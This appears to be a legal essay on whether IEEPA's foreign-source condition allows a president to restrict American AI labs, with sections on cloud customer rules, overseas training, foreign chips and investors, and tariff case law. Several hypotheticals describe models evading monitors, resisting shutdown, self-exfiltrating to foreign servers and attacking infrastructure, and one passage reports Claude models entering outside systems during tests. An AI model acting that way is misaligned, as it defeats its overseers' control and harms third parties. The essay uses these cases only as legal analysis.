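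The would-be thieves are a foreign source on both readings if the president has evidence that they are willing and able to steal the weights, such as past break-in attempts. A more ambitious claim is that the lab's poor security is itself part of the foreign threat.

The closest comparison is the grid order, in which the White House cited lax American rules because they "augment" the ability of foreign entities to create and exploit weaknesses. But the threat President Trump declared was the foreign supply of the equipment. A foreign manufacturer may have built the weakness into that equipment, whereas an American lab with poor security has created its own weakness.

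The grid order covers only "foreign-produced" equipment, which excludes anything manufactured, produced or assembled in the United States. A foreign hacker could shut down an American-made transformer with an easily guessed password as easily as a badly designed foreign one, yet the order does not apply to the American one. An insecure American lab resembles the American transformer. The order is also a new and largely untested precedent. It restricts nothing until the Energy Department issues rules, which are due by December 24, 2026, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders potential restrictions on certain foreign electric power equipment*.

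Better security can still greatly reduce a foreign threat. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 30 percent chance of stealing a lab's weights within a year, and good security would reduce that to 3 percent. The risk would not exist without the foreign service, so the threat passes the easier causal test. To pass the harder test, the president would have to show that the remaining 3 percent risk was a serious threat by itself. It might be if the model could help disable a power grid, but probably not if the model could only answer customers' billing questions.

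Neither calculation makes the poor security a foreign source. Poor security increases the chance that a foreign thief will succeed, but it originates in the lab. If a weakness became foreign whenever someone abroad might exploit it, a president could call outdated software at any American bank or hospital a foreign source too. The claim therefore fails on the strict reading. On the broad reading, the president can treat the theft threat as a whole as foreign because the thieves are foreign, even though the poor security is domestic.

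The President could still argue that stronger security at the lab would "deal with" foreign theft. That argument about the remedy is reasonable, and much easier to defend than using a theft finding to halt training. But an order about the lab's own weights and servers would also have to satisfy the foreign-interest requirement, and wanting to steal property does not give a foreign spy a legal interest in it. The government has so far relied on cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes President Trump's June 2026 AI order as directing the government to work with private companies to protect American intellectual property from adversaries.

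## Foreign chips, data centers and investors

An American lab depends on other countries even when no foreign rival, user or thief is involved. It may rent data centers abroad, train its models on chips from Taiwan and pay for both with foreign money. These links often help a president meet the foreign-interest requirement, because a foreign landlord, lender or shareholder has an interest in some of the property. They help much less with the foreign-source condition, because a foreign input to a project is not automatically the source of the danger the project poses. If an American lab's own mistake makes a model dangerous, the danger does not originate in Taiwan just because the chips were made there.

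One way to tell an input from a source is to ask whether the danger would be the same if an American supplier had provided the same thing. If it would, the foreign origin adds nothing to the danger, and the thing is only an input. The foreign equipment covered by the 2019 and 2026 orders counts as a source under this test, because an adversary might have built in a weakness that American equipment would lack. Congress did not write such a test into section 1701(a). A supporter of the broad reading could object that nobody can build a dangerous model without chips, but the same is true of copper and electricity, and a rule that counted every necessary input would treat almost any American factory as a foreign threat.

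### Foreign customers of American clouds

Foreigners who rent American compute, by contrast, decide what to do with it. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. American rules barred the sale of those chips to China but not their rental over the internet.

Two presidents used IEEPA to find out who such customers were. President Trump signed *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), Executive Order 13984, on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. The order concerned "infrastructure as a service", which is rented computing power and storage on which customers run their own software. Trump wrote that foreign hackers used American servers for their attacks, then moved to new ones and destroyed the evidence before officials could trace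 them. He relied on President Obama's 2015 finding about cyberattacks from abroad rather than declaring a new emergency.

Trump told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records of their payments, contact details and internet addresses. The department could also restrict or prohibit accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers in places where many people used American clouds for attacks. For these purposes, anyone in the United States counted as a "United States person", including a French engineer in San Francisco. This definition therefore fits the foreign-source condition better than the June 2026 export letter to Anthropic does.

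President Biden chose not to revoke the order, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted in *Biden's Latest Cyber EO Bolsters Work Underway*, and in October 2023 he extended it to AI. Section 4.2(c) of his Executive Order 14110 called for cloud providers to report any foreign person who paid to train a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. Section 4.2(d) called for foreign resellers of American cloud services to verify their own foreign customers. In a letter to the Speaker of the House, printed with the order in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden based both sections on the 2015 emergency and on "developments in associated technologies".

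Biden also wanted reports from American companies that were developing powerful models, but for those he used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about domestic industry. LawAI observed that this part of the order drew much more criticism than the part based on IEEPA. Biden regulated both groups in one order and used IEEPA only for the foreign one, though this does not prove that his lawyers thought IEEPA could not reach an American lab.

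#### The 2024 proposal

Trump had given the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules, but the department took three years. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29, covered both presidents' orders. Each provider would have to run a customer identification program and certify every year that it was up to date. The provider would collect a name, address, payment source, email address, telephone number and internet addresses from every customer, since it could not otherwise tell who was foreign. It would have to verify only the identities of foreign customers, and would keep the records for two years after a customer closed or last used the account.

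An American provider would not have to verify an American company's account unless a foreigner bought part of the service or was a "beneficial owner" of the company, meaning an individual who held at least 25 percent of it or exercised substantial control over it. If a foreign reseller failed to run an identification program, the American provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

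The reports on AI training would identify the foreign customer and disclose the training run's existence. The department left the technical threshold for a "large" model to later rules. Providers that broke the rules could face IEEPA's civil and criminal penalties, including for failing to report a training run they should have known about.

The department never put this system into effect. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (Massey, 2025) reports that Trump revoked Biden's AI order and 77 others in January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. In March 2025, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal. No final version appears to have followed.

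Revoking Biden's order removed the basis for the training reports and for the duties concerning foreign resellers that came from it. Trump's 2021 order is separate, and *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a 2025 White House message to Congress, still describes the 2015 emergency as amended by that order. The Commerce Department could therefore still require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. It might also argue that the 2021 order's general authority over records covers training runs, although that order does not mention AI.

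Export law fills only part of the gap. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on the worldwide spread of advanced chips. National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* concluded that no export control would restrict renting out cloud computing as such after the rescission. But Kharon reported that the department had warned that a provider might need a license if it knew it was helping to train a Chinese company's model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

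#### Where the cloud orders put the source

Both presidents treated the threat as foreign because the person giving the instructions was abroad, even if the servers were in Virginia. That is correct on both readings for the hackers in Trump's order.

Biden's extension is harder to defend. It would have required the provider to report a foreign start-up that trained a large model for legitimate reasons, because the model *could* later help someone attack a computer. On the strict reading, a president would need evidence that a substantial number of these customers were dangerous. But a reporting rule helps collect that evidence, and this one would have left the start-up free to train its model. An order that stopped foreigners from training models would need stronger evidence.

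### American labs in data centers abroad

When an American lab trains a model overseas, the machines are abroad and the people directing them are in the United States, the reverse of a foreign customer using an American cloud service. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The Emirati company G42 was to build it, and OpenAI and the American company Oracle were to operate it.

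A president could easily find a foreign interest in a project like this, because G42 and local suppliers would have contracts and property at the site. It would be harder to show that the threat has a foreign source. If a lab's engineers in San Francisco design a model, choose its training data, decide which safety tests to skip and then start the run on machines in Abu Dhabi, the machines look like another input, since the same run would be equally dangerous in Texas.

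A government lawyer has a good answer to this, which is that the foreign-source condition is about place. A missile fired from abroad has a foreign source even though it would do the same damage if fired from Nevada. Imagining an American substitute helps classify an ingredient, but it cannot show where a danger begins. If the model broke out of its test environment during training and attacked American hospitals, every computation that produced the attack would have taken place in Abu Dhabi. Similarly, if an American company's chemical plant in Mexico leaked gas into Texas, most people would say the gas came from Mexico, even if managers in Houston had canceled the repairs.

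The comparison with the chemical plant is fair when the danger comes from the running system, but weaker when the lab finishes training, copies the weights to California and sells access from there. By then the lab has made a separate decision at home to release the model, and where it was trained is a fact about its past.

American decisions matter more for the escaped model than for the plant. Gas can leak only from where it is stored, but a lab can move a training run to another country without changing what makes it dangerous. If the servers a hacker rents in Virginia are only tools because someone abroad directs them, a court should hesitate to call servers in Abu Dhabi the source of the threat when someone in San Francisco directs them. The government could reply that nobody in San Francisco directed the model to attack a hospital. That difference probably brings the escaped model within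 the broad reading. The result is doubtful on the strict reading, because the faulty design and the missing safeguards came from the lab.

A president would almost certainly need a new finding to cover a lab that trains a model carelessly, because the existing cyber emergency concerns a different kind of conduct. The words "originating from" in Obama's finding could help the government, but in the 2021 order Trump defined malicious cyber activity as acts outside American law that seek to compromise computer systems, which a careless lab does not seek to do.

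Export rules also give some weight to who controls chips, not just where the chips are. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs a license to receive advanced chips even at a site in another country, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The department was worried about who would control the chips. By the same reasoning, an American lab's control over a foreign site suggests treating the site as less foreign, but this is only an analogy because export law does not contain IEEPA's words about place.

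The case for a foreign source becomes much stronger if people in the host country make some of the dangerous decisions. The host government might bar American inspectors from the building, threaten to seize the weights, or order the lab to weaken a safeguard. Local engineers might run the safety tests and conceal a failure. A president could point to any of these as a foreign cause that would disappear if the run took place in Texas.

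A finding based only on location would also give the president limited power. If a lab did a fifth of its training in Abu Dhabi and the rest in Texas, the power to "deal with" the overseas run would not justify stopping the runs in Texas. The lab could also move the overseas work to the United States, where the same danger would no longer have a foreign source. A president might still prefer that because American officials could inspect the site more easily, but the danger would be closer to the people he was trying to protect.

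### Chips made in Taiwan

Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for making sub-10-nanometer logic chips in 2019, according to a 2021 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group. Nvidia designs its AI chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. If relying on foreign-made chips were enough to meet the foreign-source condition, nearly every frontier model would meet it.

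*The White House*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, proposed that the government study whether IEEPA could reach payments connected with "run away or dangerous AI models" trained or run on foreign-made chips. The proposal included models that American companies had developed for domestic use. The chapter did not claim that the law was settled.

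Section 1701(a) requires the *threat* to have its source abroad, but the chapter considered whether dependence on foreign chips meant that the *model* had its source there. A model could contain a great deal of foreign work and still be dangerous only because of what an American lab did with it.

The chapter's supporting citation has a similar gap. The chapter quoted the Congressional Research Service, which had reported that some scholars thought IEEPA would probably permit an action "primarily domestic in effect" because the world's economies are so closely connected. That view concerns how far a remedy may reach into the United States after a president has identified a foreign threat, so it does not make every danger involving imported goods a foreign one.

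The Taiwanese origin of a lab's chips adds little to the case that a threat from its models has a foreign source. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made at TSMC's factory in Arizona. If a lab trained one copy of a model on chips from Arizona and an identical copy on the same chips from Taiwan, the two would be equally dangerous, and it would make no sense for a president to have power over only one of them.

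Chips that a lab has bought and paid for may not even satisfy the foreign-interest requirement, because TSMC has no obvious interest left in them, as with the utility's old transformer. If the lab leases chips from a foreign company, that company does have an interest in them.

Two other dangers involving chips would have a foreign source. A foreign government might tamper with chips to spy on a lab or disable its safeguards, which would resemble the threat in the equipment orders. A blockade of Taiwan might also cut off the supply. A president could declare an emergency over either danger, but his remedy would have to address that danger. He could restrict suspect chips after finding that someone had tampered with them. A shortage would give him a reason to help American labs find more chips, but not to stop them from training models.

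### Foreign shareholders and lenders

OpenAI has taken large sums from abroad. In October 2024 it arranged a $4 billion credit line with nine banks, four of them foreign: Santander, SMBC, UBS and HSBC. In March 2025 it announced a $40 billion investment round led by the Japanese company SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion.

The shares and loans are property in which foreigners have an interest, so a president could probably regulate them in an emergency that met the act's other conditions. It is less clear whether a shareholder also has an interest in the lab's weights and servers, because the company, not its shareholders, ordinarily owns its assets. Government lawyers would again argue that "any interest" is broad enough to cover them.

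Neither interest makes the lab's work a foreign threat. A lab can buy the same computers with a loan from a bank in Tokyo as with one from a bank in New York. Massey pointed out that federal controls on AI investment leave a gap for deals with no foreign party. If foreign money alone could satisfy the foreign-source condition, a president could restrict a lab with Japanese shareholders but not an equally reckless lab whose shareholders all lived in California.

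President Biden's 2023 order on American investment in Chinese technology also counts against treating money as a source. The order placed the threat in China, even though some of the money behind it was American. By the same reasoning, foreign money can make an American lab's work more dangerous without making the source of the danger foreign.

An investor can become a source of the threat by using its position. A foreign government might buy shares to get a board seat and then demand access to the weights, which would be close to the theft cases. The US government can already deal with such investors without an IEEPA emergency. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments for security risks and can recommend that the president block them. LawAI counted six deals that presidents blocked on its advice between 2012 and 2024,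 all involving Chinese investors. Three of the target companies made semiconductors or the equipment to make them.

A foreign investor's pressure on a lab's safety decisions is a closer case. Suppose a foreign fund that owns 12 percent of a lab refuses to pay a promised $5 billion unless the lab releases a model before finishing its tests, and the lab gives in. On the broad reading, the fund's demand could be a substantial part of the threat's source. It might be enough on the strict reading too, if the lab's records showed that managers had planned to finish the tests and could not find the money elsewhere. If the fund had only asked about the release date, as an American shareholder might, the decision to hurry would be the lab's own.

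## Dangers that arise inside an American lab

An American lab can be dangerous even if no foreign investor, rival, thief or customer is involved. Suppose a lab with American owners and staff trains a model in Texas on chips it has paid for. An engineer might mistakenly connect the unfinished model to a hospital's network, where it might delete patient records. The model might disable the lab's monitoring and keep running after staff tried to stop it. Or an employee could use the model to rob an American bank.

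A president could not use IEEPA on these facts. Every person, machine and decision is in the United States, so there is no foreign source under either the broad or the strict reading. Judges who disagreed about President Trump's tariffs still recognized this limit in *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump*, which the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for trade cases, decided in August 2025. Four concurring judges noted that Congress had withdrawn the power to regulate purely domestic transactions. Four dissenters, who would have upheld the tariffs, listed a foreign source among the act's requirements and read the 1977 House report as excluding purely domestic problems.

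A model that could kill a million Americans would be an "unusual and extraordinary threat" by any standard, but section 1701(a) also requires the threat to have a foreign source. Without one, the president would have to rely on a law that lacks this condition, such as the Defense Production Act, or ask Congress for a new law.

Few real labs are as isolated as the one in Texas. A government lawyer would look for something foreign in the harm the model did, the places it reached or the people who built it.

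### Harm that reaches other countries

If the Texas model attacked hospitals in Germany, the president could argue that the damage was abroad and that it hurt American relations with a close ally. That would help show a threat to "foreign policy", one of the three kinds of harm that section 1701(a) covers. But the source of the threat would still be in Texas, just as smoke that drifts into Canada from a Detroit factory still comes from Detroit.

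The argument is stronger if a foreign government reacts. Suppose Germany responds to the attack by threatening to stop selling parts that American chip factories need. German officials would have chosen to do that, so an emergency over the lost supply would probably meet the foreign-source condition. The president could then look for parts elsewhere or restrict their export from the United States.

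The President might also want to shut down the lab to satisfy Germany. But if a foreign complaint were enough to give him that power, he could regulate almost any American company whose products annoyed another country. For example, a European threat to tax American beef over the hormones in it would then let him set rules for ranchers in Nebraska.

A danger could also return to the United States from abroad, as it would if an American model caused a run on banks in London and the panic spread to New York. A president who called that a foreign source would be using "source" to mean the route the danger took, which is the word's least natural meaning. On the broad reading, he might have a better argument if he could show that the British banks were unusually fragile and that this made the panic much worse, though on the strict reading the source would still be the lab.

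### A model that copies itself to foreign servers

The president has a better argument that a threat has a foreign source if the model escapes abroad. Suppose the Texas model rents servers in Iceland with stolen credit card numbers and copies itself onto them. The lab deletes the original, but a week later the copies begin attacking American power companies. The attacks start in Iceland, and nobody in the United States directs the copies or can switch them off. This makes the case importantly different from a training run in Abu Dhabi that engineers in San Francisco still control.

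If a cattle virus leaked from an American laboratory, spread through herds in Mexico and returned two years later with imported cattle, a vet would trace the first outbreak to the laboratory and the new infections to Mexico. Similarly, the model's escape has a domestic source on both readings, but the continuing attacks from Iceland have a foreign source on the broad reading and quite possibly on the strict one.

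The president would therefore have to declare an emergency over the copies and address them in his orders. He could forbid Americans to pay the Icelandic hosting company or to sell computing power to anyone running the model. An order stopping the lab's other training runs would do nothing about the copies. He could defend it by arguing that more models were likely to escape, but the source of that danger would be inside the United States, in Texas.

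The argument that the threat has a foreign source is weak before a model has escaped. President Clinton's 1994 export-control emergency also rested on a prediction, but he was predicting what buyers abroad would do. A predicted escape starts with the American lab and its model, and a foreign server is only a place the model might go. If a possible foreign destination were enough, any model with an internet connection would be a foreign threat.

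How many copies were running in each country, and how active they were, would also matter. If 90 equally active copies were running in the United States and 10 in Iceland, a tenth of the threat would come from abroad, which is probably too little on either reading. The president's case would be stronger if Iceland's government refused to shut the servers down, because foreign officials would then be choosing to let the attacks continue.

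### Foreign staff

The foreign-source condition depends on where a threat originates, not on the nationality of the person who causes it. A mistake by a French engineer in San Francisco therefore has a domestic source, as it would if an American colleague had made it. The engineer's employment contract is property in which a foreign national has an interest, so an order about it could meet the foreign-interest requirement and still fail because the threat did not come from abroad.

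Where an engineer works matters more than where she comes from. If an engineer in the lab's London office turned off a safeguard and the model then damaged American hospitals, one cause of the damage would be in London, even if she came from Ohio. On the broad reading, that cause could be a substantial part of the source. On the strict reading, the answer would depend on how the mistake happened. If a manager in San Francisco had approved the change, or had let one person remove a safeguard without any check, most of the source would still be American.

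Declaring an emergency over mistakes made in London would also give the president little power over the lab's work in California. The lab could move the London team to the United States, and the same mistakes would then have a domestic source.

### Anthropic's test incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic reported, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that its Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The company traced the incidents to a mistake in the test setup and to reckless behavior by the models.

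That explanation would be the same whether the owner of an affected system was in Ohio or Japan. Classifying the incidents by the victims' location would make some domestic and others foreign, although the same kind of failure caused them all. A president would need a foreign cause as well as a foreign victim. The cause might be foreign if, for example, a contractor abroad had set up a test badly or a foreign group had taken control of a model during the test.

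### The "deal with" requirement

The foreign-source condition limits which threats a president can declare. Once he has declared one, the "deal with" requirement lets him use IEEPA's powers only to address that threat and not "for any other purpose".

Together, the two rules create a problem for a president whose real concern is a lab's own model. If he declares an emergency over "dangerous AI models", stopping the lab plainly deals with the threat, but the threat's source is American. He could instead declare one over "foreign theft of AI models", which has a foreign source, but his order would then have to deal with theft.

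In *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. United States* (May 2025), the Court of International Trade held that President Trump's tariffs over illegal drugs failed this requirement. The tariffs were 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico, and 10 and later 20 percent on goods from China. The twelve states that challenged them did not deny that drug trafficking was an unusual and extraordinary threat, but argued that the tariffs did not deal with it, and the three judges agreed.

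The judges read "deal with" as requiring "a direct link between an act and the problem it purports to address". In their examples, a tax deals with a budget deficit by raising revenue, and a dam deals with flooding by holding back a river.

The judges then compared the tariffs with the threat Trump had cited in declaring an emergency, which was the failure of the Canadian, Mexican and Chinese governments to arrest traffickers and intercept drugs. Charging an importer a duty on lawful goods, such as Canadian lumber, does not help anyone in Canada catch traffickers. The government also argued that the tariffs discouraged smugglers from hiding drugs in ordinary shipments. The judges answered that Trump's orders had not identified this as the threat, and that smugglers do not pay duty on their drugs.

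The government mainly replied that leverage counts. Its lawyer told the Court of International Trade that the purpose of the tariffs was "to create pressure" on other countries to change their behavior. There was some evidence that the pressure worked. Two days after announcing the tariffs, Trump found that Canada and Mexico had taken immediate steps against trafficking and postponed their tariffs for a month.

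The judges objected that the requirement would exclude nothing if a president could burden anything until someone else dealt with the threat. They did not decide whether the strategy was wise or effective. They contrasted the tariffs with two older measures that had directly affected a problem. President Nixon's 1971 surcharge affected the balance of trade, and limits on travel to Cuba reduced the hard currency reaching its government.

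The objection is strong, but a strict direct-link test would endanger ordinary sanctions. President Carter froze Iranian assets in 1979 after Iranians seized American embassy staff, and the freeze could help free the hostages only by putting pressure on their captors. A court could distinguish the two cases because Carter froze the property of the government he was trying to influence, while Trump taxed the trade of companies that had nothing to do with drugs. The trade court did not say how close the connection must be.

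### What the higher courts decided

The Federal Circuit agreed that the drug tariffs were unlawful. The majority held that the power to "regulate … importation" in section 1702 did not cover tariffs like these, and it did not rely on the "deal with" requirement.

Judge Richard Taranto, dissenting for four judges, rejected the direct-link test. He pointed out that the act does not require a "direct link" or require the goods a president restricts to be the source of the threat. In his view, a measure reasonably designed to work as leverage could deal with a threat.

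The Supreme Court's February 2026 judgment against the tariffs did not depend on the direct-link test either. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in dissent that presidents had often used tariffs "to obtain leverage with foreign nations", according to the Washington Examiner's *Kavanaugh slams ‘serious practical consequences’ of Supreme Court’s tariff ruling*. *The Right Argument, But The Wrong Statutory Box*, an article in a student law review, adds that he endorsed Taranto's analysis. But Kavanaugh's remark about leverage concerned the long history of tariff laws, so it only indirectly supports a loose reading of "deal with" in IEEPA.

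A lower court could therefore adopt the direct-link test or Taranto's looser approach. It could also ask for a "reasonable relation" between the measure and the emergency, as an appeals court did in 1975 when it upheld Nixon's surcharge under the older law. An AI lab would probably sue in an ordinary district court, because the trade court's special jurisdiction covers tariffs and imports. One such district court, in Washington, called the requirement "a low bar".

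### A thin foreign link and a broad order

Suppose officials expect a model to cause $500 million of damage a year, with $450 million from accidents and domestic misuse and $50 million from foreign attacks. If the president declares an emergency over all the damage, the foreign share is 10 percent, which is probably too small to meet the foreign-source condition on either reading. If he declares one over the foreign attacks alone, the source is entirely foreign, but 90 percent of the benefit of shutting the model down would come from preventing accidents and domestic misuse, which are not part of the declared threat.

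Section 1701(b) does not require the president to choose the narrowest measure that would work. Embargoes routinely burden people who have done nothing wrong. The limits on travel to Cuba, for example, applied to tourists who had no interest in helping its government, though each tourist's spending could contribute to the problem the limits addressed. When most of an order's effect has no connection with the declared threat, however, a challenger can argue that the president is violating the section's ban on using the act for "any other purpose".

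A president can find a foreign link to almost any domestic policy. In a commentary on the tariff ruling, the Cato Institute imagined a president in 2029 who declares a climate emergency, links fossil fuels to foreign adversaries and bans imports of gasoline-powered cars. It said technology policy, public health and financial privacy also have international dimensions.

The Supreme Court's decision is less of an obstacle to such an order than the commentary suggests. The Court ruled out tariffs under the Act, but section 1702 still expressly allows a president to prohibit imports. A challenger to the car ban would therefore need other arguments, including that the climate threat did not have a substantial foreign source or that the ban did not deal with the foreign part of the threat. A challenger to an order against an AI lab would also need other arguments, because that order would not involve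 a tariff.

### A worked example

Suppose an American lab is two months into a four-month training run. In internal tests, the model hides some of its actions from the lab's monitors and accesses computers it is not supposed to reach. Nobody outside the lab has used the model. The president wants the lab to stop training.

The test results describe a domestic danger, so his lawyers suggest basing the emergency on foreign theft, foreign misuse or foreign rivalry. They have credible evidence for each. A foreign intelligence service has tried to break into the lab, hackers abroad are looking for a model like this one, and Chinese companies are making rapid progress. The president considers four measures:

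- rules for protecting the model's weights and the lab's servers
- a ban on access by people abroad
- a ban on releasing the model to anyone, including Americans
- a halt to training

The table shows how well each measure would deal with each threat, mainly under the trade court's direct-link test. It assumes the president has met the foreign-source condition. In the rivalry column, the declared threat is China's progress, because a finding about reckless American development would have trouble meeting that condition. This is an analysis of a hypothetical case, and no court appears to have ruled on any of these combinations.

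| Measure | Foreign theft of the weights | Foreign misuse of the model | Foreign rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security rules | Fits | Arguable | Arguable |
| Ban on foreign access | Arguable | Fits | Arguable |
| Ban on any release | Fails | Arguable | Arguable but weak |
| Halt to training | Fails, except perhaps as a short pause | Fails | Fails, except perhaps as part of a mutual pause |

#### Security rules and foreign access

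Security rules address theft directly. They also help prevent misuse before a model is released, because attackers abroad could get it only by stealing it or using someone's login. After release, most attackers would open their own accounts, so the rules would help much less.

A ban on foreign access would directly address foreign misuse but would do less to prevent theft. It would keep the weights away from contractors and employees in other countries who might copy them, but it would not stop hackers, who do not rely on authorized access.

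Both measures could slow a rival that learns by copying American models. The effect on China depends on how much of its progress comes from copying, which is uncertain. A ban limited to users in China would be easier to defend than one that also covered Canada and Japan.

Security rules are the best answer to theft. But the foreign-interest requirement could make them harder to impose than the ban on foreign access, because the lab may own its servers outright, with no foreign interest in them.

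#### A ban on release

A ban on release would not make the weights harder to steal, because they sit on the same servers whether or not the lab has customers. To justify the ban by the risk of foreign misuse, the president would again need evidence that people abroad would hide behind American accounts. His case would be stronger if the lab planned to publish the weights, because it could not then keep foreigners from using them.

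A release ban could also stop Chinese companies from training on the model's answers. But it would deprive the lab of income it could use to stay ahead of them, so the ban might help those companies as much as it hurt them.

#### A halt to training

The halt the president wants has the weakest connection to all three threats. The weights already exist after two months of training, so a thief could still take them if the lab stopped today. A short pause might deal with theft if the lab needed three weeks to move the weights to safer servers and training during those weeks would make them much more dangerous. That would not justify an indefinite halt.

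Training a model also doesn't give anyone abroad access to it. The government could reply that foreigners cannot misuse a model that the lab never finishes. That is true, but the same is true of any product a foreigner might one day misuse, from a drone to a chemistry textbook. The trade court rejected the leverage argument for a similar reason: that argument would have justified any use of the act. Under Taranto's looser approach, the question would be harder to decide if officials had evidence that no safeguard could keep foreign attackers out.

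Rivalry is an even stranger basis for a halt, since stopping an American lab would probably help China catch up.

A mutual pause could change that, because if China had agreed to stop similar training in return, the American halt would be part of a bargain that slowed Chinese progress. Taranto's view of leverage somewhat supports this argument. The trade court's test supports it less, since the halt would affect China only through a decision made in Beijing. Taranto was also defending pressure on foreign governments, whereas here the burden would fall on an American company.

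#### Reaching the halt by another route

A president might ban foreign access and promise to lift the ban once the lab stopped training. The ban would address foreign misuse, and it could put heavy pressure on the lab, as the June 2026 export controls did on Anthropic.

Under the trade court's test, the ban would be lawful only to the extent that it dealt with foreign misuse. Keeping it in place to force the lab to stop training would be using it as leverage, this time against an American company. LawAI has suggested requiring the lab to pass a safety evaluation before it sells to foreigners, which is easier to defend because the evaluation concerns the model those foreigners would use.

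The president could also put all three findings into one order. That would help if a court doubted one of the foreign sources, but it would do little to justify the halt, which has a separate problem under each finding.

The findings leave out the test results that first made the president want to halt training. Suppose the foreign spies and the hackers gave up and China's companies fell years behind, but the model kept hiding its actions from the lab. If the president would still want training halted, the halt addresses a danger inside the lab.

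## Whether courts will review the president's finding at all

A lab that wants to dispute a president's claim that a threat is foreign must first persuade a judge to consider the question. Nothing in IEEPA forbids such a lawsuit. But no court appears to have rejected an IEEPA finding because the threat's source was domestic, and nobody asked a court to do so in the leading cases.

### Who can sue, and whom

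A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. A lab that had to abandon a training run because of an IEEPA order would have standing, but a citizen who merely thought the president was misusing the act would not.

Companies that an order hurts indirectly can often sue too. In the 2025 tariff case at the Court of International Trade, the government objected that none of the five small businesses suing had proved it had paid the new duties, and that two had not said when they would next import anything. The judges replied that a business can rely on "economic logic" to connect a tariff with its losses. They found it enough that MicroKits, one of those two, expected to pause operations when it ran out of parts because it could not order more from China at the new rates. By the same reasoning, a software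 company that had built its product on a lab's model could probably challenge an order that shut the model down. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued in June 2026, was in roughly that position.

The lawsuit would usually name the officials who carry out the order, since courts are very reluctant to issue commands to a president. The trade court dismissed President Trump from the tariff case but let it continue against the customs service and other defendants. In the best-known precedent, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), steel companies successfully sued Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer after President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War. An AI lab would probably sue the Secretary of Commerce or the Treasury.

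A company could also disobey the order and argue in its defense that the order was invalid. Few companies would choose this, because their executives could go to prison if the court upheld the order.

### The president is not an agency

Most lawsuits against the federal government rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or unlawful. That law doesn't cover a threat finding, because the president makes it rather than an agency.

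The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Massachusetts had lost a House seat after the 1990 census, partly because of how the Commerce Department counted federal employees living overseas, and it argued that the method was arbitrary. The Court answered that the last step in dividing up the seats was the president's report to Congress, which could not be reviewed under the act. Congress had not expressly included the president in the act, and out of respect for his constitutional position the justices would not assume that it had meant to. They said courts could still decide whether his actions were constitutional.

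A lab can sue an agency that carries out the president's order under the Administrative Procedure Act. If the Commerce Department wrote a rule under an IEEPA emergency and applied it to a company the emergency did not cover, the company could ask a court to set the rule aside. Opponents of the Tornado Cash sanctions won such a case against the Treasury, but they were disputing the Treasury's own decision about what counted as property. An agency that enforces an IEEPA order normally accepts the president's finding of a threat and makes no finding of its own about where the threat comes from.

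### Claims that the president exceeded the statute

A lab could avoid the 1946 act by bringing an *ultra vires* claim, which asks a court to stop officials from using a power that no law gives them. Courts have long allowed such claims, and the Court of International Trade relied on that tradition in 2025, citing decisions that let a judge ask whether a president misread a statute, skipped a required procedure or exceeded the power Congress gave him.

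*Dalton v. Specter* (1994) limits these claims. Senator Arlen Specter and others sued to stop the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, arguing that officials had broken the procedures in a 1990 law on closing military bases. The Supreme Court ruled against them on two points that matter for IEEPA.

A president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Otherwise, a lab could turn every dispute about IEEPA into a constitutional claim, which *Franklin* allows courts to review. The justices distinguished the steel case because Truman's lawyers had conceded that no statute authorized the seizure, whereas a president who invokes IEEPA claims statutory authority.

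In Dalton v. Specter, the Supreme Court held that courts cannot review a decision that Congress left to the president's discretion. The law at issue, on closing military bases, let the president approve or reject a list of closures for any reason, so a judge had no standard to apply. The Court assumed, without deciding, that courts could hear some other claims that a president had violated a statute.

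For IEEPA, then, much depends on whether Congress left the source of a threat to the president's judgment.

### What the act leaves to the president's judgment

Section 1701(a) allows the president to use his powers against a threat "which has its source" abroad "if the President declares a national emergency". The president decides whether to declare the emergency, but Congress did not write that the powers are available when he *finds* or *determines* that the source is foreign.

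Elsewhere in the act, Congress expressly referred to the president's determination. He may restrict humanitarian donations, for example, if he "determines" that they would seriously impair his ability to deal with the emergency. A lab could argue that Congress knew how to make the president's opinion decisive and chose not to do so for the source of the threat.

The government's best textual reply is that the reporting rules require the president to tell Congress why he "believes" the circumstances amount to a threat with a foreign source, which suggests that his belief is enough. The lab could answer that a duty to explain a belief does not make the belief correct, and that the reporting rules are in a separate section from the one that grants the power.

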